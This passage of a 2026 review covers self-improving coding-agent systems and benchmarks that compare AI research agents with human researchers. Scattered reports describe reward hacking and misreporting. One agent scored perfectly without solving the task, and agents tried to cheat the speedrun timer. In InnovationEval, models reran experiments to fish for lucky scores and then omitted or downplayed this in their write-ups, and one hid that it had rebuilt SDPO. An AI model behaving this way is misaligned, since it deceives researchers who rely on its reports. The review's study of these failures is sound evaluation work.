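Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the single improver with a growing archive of coding agents that edit their own source code. The archive began with one simple agent. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model's weights never changed. Each new agent came from four steps:

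1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log from a task it failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents in the main experiment attempt 200.

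A child that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores below its parent. The chance that the system picks an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half of its tasks and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 40 per cent but has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. This keeps one early success from taking over the search.

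The main experiment used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks. The score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark.

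The agents' changes were practical. They learned to edit part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, to try again when an attempt had changed only test files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Some of these changes use more computation on each task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. In a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

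Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, search tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best-scoring parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version in which the first agent makes every edit is an important control, because the agent doing the editing stays the same while the agents it produces improve. This version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so only the other 11 are evidence that the agents became better at improving agents.

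The full system's 11-point lead on SWE-bench came from a run that cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run with the frozen searcher. The frozen version's progress had already tapered off, so more money might not have closed the gap, but a longer run would have settled the question. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The 10-point gap there is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, unless results vary much more with a frozen searcher.

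The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct indication of the quality of the edits. It was 51 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit. It was also 32.5 per cent in the version without an archive, even though those agents edited themselves. Self-editing seems to have helped only when the system could go back to earlier agents.

The best SWE-bench agent kept its advantage with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5 per cent of tasks against the first agent's 19.0 per cent. The best Polyglot agent was developed with o3-mini, and when Zhang and colleagues switched it to Claude models, it scored only 1.2 to 1.3 points higher than the first agent. Both comparisons measure how well an agent solves programming tasks, not how well it improves other agents.

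### Poor scores with good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with the later success of their descendants. For methods that choose parents by score, the correlation was only between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's score accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' success.

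Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours parents whose clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, passes a larger share of tests. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its children pass 9 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its children pass 18 of 30. A has the better score, but the system favours B because B's clade has passed 22 of 40 tests and A's only 15. It picks parents by Thompson sampling, which LLMasTool also uses to choose types of change, so agents with few results still get some chances.

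The clade estimate correlated with descendants' success at 0.63 to 0.78. It has an advantage in predicting later descendants because it is built from existing ones, and for a new agent it is just the agent's own score. Still, ordinary scores correlated only weakly with descendants' success, which is a problem for any loop that assumes its highest-scoring agent is the best starting point.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. It assigns tests one at a time, so an agent that keeps failing stops using the budget. At the end, it rates each agent by a cautious estimate of its success rate, which guards against choosing one that got lucky on a few tests. If the estimate is the fifth percentile of the plausible rates, an agent that passed 2 out of 2 tests gets 0.37, while one that passed 55 out of 100 gets 0.47.

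On SWE-bench, the new method's best agent scored 56.7 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50 per cent for SICA, a similar system that always builds on its best agent. It also used 2.38 times less processor time. All three scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of 30 or 60 tasks. If so, the new method beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only one or two tasks, and the reduction in processor time is the more impressive result.

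Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of the prospects of each clade (an agent and its descendants) could match a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs takes no resources. The actual system can only estimate those prospects. People also designed its rule for choosing parents, so its results show that a better search procedure helps but don't show that an agent can discover one.

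*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead changes how an agent revises its own code. In earlier systems, an agent usually did this after looking at one failed attempt at one task. The newer system follows a rule, again designed by people, that gives the agent controlled comparisons so it can see which differences between agents affect results across tasks.

### Hyperagents: an editable improvement procedure

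The Darwin Gödel Machine analyses failures and suggests improvements through a fixed step written for programming. Jenny Zhang, who led that project, and her colleagues made the step editable in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that can rewrite the task agent or itself. The method for choosing parents and the evaluator remain fixed in the main experiments.

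Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose fixed step suits programming, made a similar gain. The more interesting tests were outside programming. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In another, it writes a reward function, the formula used to train a simulated robot, and the score depends on how well the robot then moves.

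| Method | Paper review, accuracy | Robot rewards, score |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents significantly outperformed the version with a frozen meta agent on both tasks, but their lead over the hand-adapted system was not significant. An editable procedure could therefore replace some of the human work of adapting a system to a new field.

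The paper-review figures exaggerate the improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Tossing a coin to accept or reject each paper would score about 0.5. The frozen version's median of zero after 100 iterations suggests that it usually failed to fix the format, so the comparison mainly shows which searcher could fix it. The robot task is a better guide because the first agent occasionally produced a working reward, but the gap there is smaller.

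The transfer experiment is the most direct test of whether the searcher improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the first two fields and had them improve an agent in a third field, where the task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, allowed 50 iterations, and measured how far the best new agent outscored the starting one on held-out problems, which they call improvement@50.

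The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0.0, compared with 0.630 for the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which rewrites code. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved 0.0 in the same kind of test, so whatever they had learned about improving agents did not carry over to mathematics.

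The transferred hyperagents had added their own records of past scores and notes on what had worked. In one note from the paper-review task, a hyperagent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. Keeping such records and notes could help in almost any field. But the mathematics test also started from an agent that failed on format, so part of the 0.630 again comes from fixing that failure.

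The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs where the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 iterations, systems that began with transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 and systems that started afresh scored 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Improving a good human design was harder still. The loop raised the score of ProofAutoGrader, an existing grading agent, from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent on the full benchmark.

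### An outer loop around autoresearch

*Hyperagents* does not involve training language models. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) applied the idea to Karpathy's autoresearch program. Their inner loop is a restricted version of autoresearch that changes the settings of a 50-million-parameter model but not its depth or width. An outer loop tries to improve how the inner loop searches. The same DeepSeek model makes the proposals in both loops.

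The outer loop has two parts. Every five experiments, an adviser looks at the results, freezes settings that have repeatedly failed to help and suggests others. Every ten experiments, a mechanism writer reads the inner loop's code and makes four calls to the language model to list search methods from other fields, pick one that addresses the loop's current weakness, specify how to connect it, and write the Python code. If the new code loads without an error, it replaces the old search code while the experiment continues.

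Qu and Lu compared four groups of three searches, with 30 five-minute training runs per search. The table shows how far the best val_bpb fell below the starting score.

| Outer loop | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Adviser | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Adviser and mechanism writer | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| Mechanism writer, but its code did not take effect | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.034 |

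The paper describes the full system's result as a fivefold improvement over the inner loop alone. Nearly all of the improvement came from a smaller batch size. The starting batch of 524,288 tokens was too large for five minutes of training on the GPU used, and the successful runs cut it to a half or a quarter. Karpathy's agent had also halved the batch during an ordinary autoresearch session.

The inner loop missed this because it first tried a larger batch, which made the score worse, and then kept proposing the same two small changes, with up to 22 failures in a row. The adviser added to the problem by freezing the batch size after the failed increase. In the two successful runs of the full system, the mechanism writer had added code that blocks recently tried values or forces the loop to vary different settings, which plausibly explains the discovery.

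The last group casts doubt on this explanation. Its new search code never took effect, but two of its three runs found the smaller batch anyway. Four of the 12 runs found it in total. If new search code had made no difference, at least two of those four would still have fallen in the full system's group about 24 per cent of the time. The full system's lead over the inner loop alone is about twice the standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs per group, and Qu and Lu themselves call for at least ten.

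The groups had equal numbers of training runs but not equal total compute. Each mechanism-writing session added four language-model calls and about three minutes. Two sessions added about six minutes to 150 minutes of training, so the extra time is unlikely to explain the gain. A random search over the same settings would be a more useful control, since it could easily have tried a smaller batch within 30 runs.

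A preliminary run also failed without any visible error. A bug made the program return to the original search code every time, so the run tested none of the new mechanisms it was meant to test. Qu and Lu fixed the bug before the reported runs. A loop that rewrites its own code needs a check that the new version is running, just as Li's dashcam system needed a check that its settings took effect.

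### How to test for a better searcher

Let *M*<sub>0</sub> be the original searcher and *M<sub>t</sub>* the searcher after *t* generations of changes. Give each the same starting program and budget *k*, freeze it, and let *S*(*M*, *k*) be the average held-out score of the best program it finds. The gain in searching ability is then

$$\Delta_t=S(M_t,k)-S(M_0,k)$$

This comparison generalizes the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*. Both searchers start from the same program, so the effect of a better searcher can be separated from that of a better starting point.

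The budget has to include language-model calls as well as test runs, or a new searcher may win only by using more compute. The tasks have to be new, because a searcher can learn facts about one task, such as the right batch size, that are useless elsewhere. The test has to cover several generations, because one successful rewrite may only fix an obvious weakness in the original. Progress accelerates only if later generations produce larger gains than earlier ones for the same budget.

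| System | Frozen original as control | Equal compute | New tasks for the searcher | Several generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Yes | Same limits, but the original may use less | Yes, five tasks with one chosen improver | Gains over one to three rounds with GPT-4, losses with weaker models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, 39% against 50% | No, about $10,000 against $22,000 | None in a later test on mathematics grading | Scores rose, but searching ability not measured separately |
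| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Compares selection rules designed by people | Less processor time than its rivals | Tests the final agent, not the searcher | Predicts descendants' success, but does not measure gains in searching |
| Hyperagents | Yes, five runs each | Equal iterations | Yes, mathematics grading | No significant advantage after 200 iterations |
| Bilevel Autoresearch | Yes, three runs each | Equal training runs, extra language-model calls | No | No |

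Hyperagents come closest to passing. Their transfer experiment has a frozen control, repeated runs and a new field, and it shows that an edited searcher can beat a very simple original. A harder version would start with an agent that already answers in the right format and an expert-tuned searcher. It would also count the compute used in the earlier runs that produced the better searcher, since those runs are worthwhile only if people can reuse that searcher often enough.

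None of the systems shows accelerating self-improvement. STOP has the clearest round-by-round measurements, but they cover only a few rounds on one puzzle. Zhang and colleagues state that *Hyperagents* does not establish self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

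## Agent progress measured against human research

A search loop's score shows how much its best script improves on the starting script, but a 2 per cent gain could take a researcher an afternoon or a month. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 therefore compare agents with what people have achieved. Agents found almost nothing in some of these evaluations and beat experts in one. Much of the difference comes from the choice of problem, budget and human comparison.

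### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of these comparisons use the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest from which Karpathy's agent borrowed smear and backout. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs until its cross-entropy loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest script holds the record. They may change the architecture, the optimiser, the hyperparameters and the low-level code. The nanochat leaderboard also ranks scripts by training time, but the model must reach a target score on a set of tests instead of a target loss.

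Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Each record comes with its code and a description. Some ideas spread beyond the contest, including the Muon optimiser, which the third record introduced and developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. Other tricks may work only at the contest's small scale of 124 million parameters.

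The same script runs at slightly different speeds on different machines, so contestants first rerun the current record, and only their improvement over that rerun counts. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds. The contestant's rerun took 86.74 seconds and the new script took 86.22, so the maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official record and entered a new record of 85.58.

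*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turned this history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the script behind one record and has to match the next record. It may also get a hint in one of three formats, which range from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. The reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints, and the best agents recovered less than half of the human speed-up. With a hint, the task mainly tests whether an agent can implement someone else's idea. The models tested are now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

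### Four records credited to agents

By April 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI system alongside a human contributor. With help from Claude Code, METR classified every record by how non-obvious its idea was and where the idea came from. Ideas classified as shallow or moderate together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. One person, for example, gained 30 per cent mainly by switching to a newly released attention library. Most of the first 20 records caught up with existing research, but a third of the later ones introduced an original idea.

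The first three AI systems, Hiverge, Locus and Aster, mainly improved how the GPUs share work, calculate the loss and read from memory. *Aster* (2026) puts their gains at 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 per cent. The fourth, Station, changed the learning-rate schedule and began training on shorter sequences. It also found that compiled code had been ignoring the attention-window setting. People had missed this bug for months, and Li's dashcam system had one of the same kind.

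METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate and found no original idea among them. A random sample of recent human records would look much the same, so four cases cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The record list also omits failed attempts, how much compute the agents used and how closely people directed them.

### What a 1 per cent gain costs

In a July follow-up, METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun and measured the cost. It calculated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

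This calculation requires an estimate of what human progress costs. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together gained 9.8 per cent. The researchers combined these recollections with a language model's estimates for other records and settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two reported for the six records.

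Six models started from the 78th record, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when the researchers reran the scripts. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, which is worth one or two typical human records. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

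| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure exceeds what any run was allowed to spend, so it presumably assumes that more spending would have found nothing further.

The agents and humans also had unequal compute. Each agent had 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. The human cost excludes compute, but this omission is small because the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically or raise the largest speed-up.

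The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas. Those ideas accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent had found by timing the steps in its training logs. One rejected change let training run past its planned end and stopped it as soon as the loss reached the target. Agents had also tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test, so the researchers moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit.

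Some models had memorized solutions to older versions of the problem. In a run that started from the 12th record, set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that a person had added in the 14th. The researchers left such runs out of their main results. No model showed signs of having memorized the records after the 78th, but by then people and earlier agents had already found the easier improvements.

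A developer can also spoil the comparison by training a model on the speedrun itself. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes agents trained this way with reinforcement learning. According to METR, OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do the same.

### A contest with more left to find

Agents did much better in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs with 18 models in August 2026. The runs used the newer optimiser speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings (Bakouch, *the era of (auto) research*, 2026). The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the same loss of 3.28. The starting script took 3,290 steps and the best human entry took 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after nearly nine days, closing 82 per cent of that gap, and Opus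 5 closed 54 per cent.

Better models explain only part of the contrast with the July results, because two models took part in both. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8.3 per cent here, but it had cut training time by only about 1.5 per cent from the 78th record. GPT-5.5 cut steps by 1.7 per cent and time by 1 per cent. Steps and time are different measures, but the starting points probably matter more. The models started from a tuned baseline here, while in July they started from a script that contestants had been improving for almost two years. In NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology that Prime Intellect also describes, agents recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress.

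The agents in the optimiser speedrun had no internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method. Their winning changes resembled published ones, which the agents may have known from training. Fable 5's result is therefore good evidence that an agent can choose, combine and tune known ideas, but weak evidence that it can invent new ones. The percentages also somewhat overstate typical performance, since each comes from a model's best run. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, or 8 per cent of the gap.

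Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones ran better experiments. The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Stronger models also retested old failures after the script had changed. Late in its search, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that improved the score together, although each change made it worse alone. A loop that tests one change at a time and reverts every failure would miss these pairs.

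### InnovationEval

A speedrun rewards many small gains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a test called InnovationEval to see whether an agent could find one substantial new method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test compares the agent's work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique developed by humans in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

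Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to develop a new method for post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour. This included proposing the ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing baseline. Neither had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments. At similar training times, and without the gain from reruns, the figure was 15 per cent. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods available to the model. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

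Both agents nevertheless presented their work as a success. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated near-identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both agents described their mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on. A researcher who uses such an agent therefore has to check the experiment logs as well as the final report.

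Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match SDPO even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. These agents evidently still find it difficult to implement an idea, even when they don't have to come up with it.

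Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. No InnovationEval result for it seems to have been published by early December 2026. SDPO would probably not be a fair test for it, because each new generation of models has to be tested on a paper too recent to be in its training data.

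The comparison also rests on a single paper, and a different one could have given a much higher or lower figure. SDPO is a published success, and many human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to match it. The 15 per cent figure therefore compares the agents with a good result, not with an average researcher under the same conditions.

### Experts with the same budget

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested people and models under the same conditions in *TasteVal*. They recruited 24 experts for eight unpublished research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The expert or model only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours of compute on one H100. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of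 2.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The comparison somewhat favoured the experts, because it used their best attempt at each task but averaged six runs by each model. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts in the same experiments have doubled only every 14.6 months.

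The difference in budget may explain why agents beat experts here but did so poorly in InnovationEval, which allowed 75 times as much computing. METR cites two earlier benchmarks in which agents were ahead of people on small budgets but fell behind on large ones. The tasks also differ, though. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on such tasks reveals little about research whose outcome is hard to score. OpenRSI, which is still in preview, plans a much larger comparison of agents with human training recipes, using up to about 21,000 H100-hours per run.

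### The laboratories' own figures

Most of these tests have an agent work alone, but researchers in AI laboratories work with agents every day. This is the main reason to think that agents already contribute more than the tests suggest. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 455* that AI has automated a major part of AI research, because most people he meets at the leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems.

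Anthropic has published the most specific figures. According to METR, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company reported that they were merging eight times as much code. Heavy users of the earlier Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3, according to a post quoted in *wunan's shortform*.

The fourfold figure measures people's impressions of their own productivity. In its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because finishing tasks faster does not make the work more valuable in the same proportion. The eightfold figure measures the amount of code, and writing code is only part of research. In a second note from July, METR (2026) gives a formula for turning faster coding into a researcher's overall gain in output, *U*:

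$$U=\left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *β* is the share of time that the researcher spent on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster coding has become, and *σ* is how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. Suppose coding took 40 per cent of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast. The overall gain is 1.8 times if *σ* is 0.5, 2.3 times as *σ* approaches 1, and 3.8 times if *σ* is 2. Nobody knows the right value for AI research. According to METR's summary, Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, concludes that the gain for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly above 2 times. A gain of that size would not necessarily make models improve twice as fast, because faster coding does not supply more GPUs for experiments.

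Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Staff surveyed about Mythos Preview were also less enthusiastic than the fourfold figure suggests, and only 4 of 18 thought the model could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic has described one experiment in more detail, in which nine automated researchers worked in parallel on training strong models with supervision from weaker ones. The baselines were four methods from earlier papers that people had tuned, so the experiment did not compare the agents with human researchers working on the problem at the same time with the same compute.

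A randomised experiment can measure AI's effect on researchers directly. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), every participant had eight working hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI model, so the pilot did not measure how much faster either group was than people working without one.
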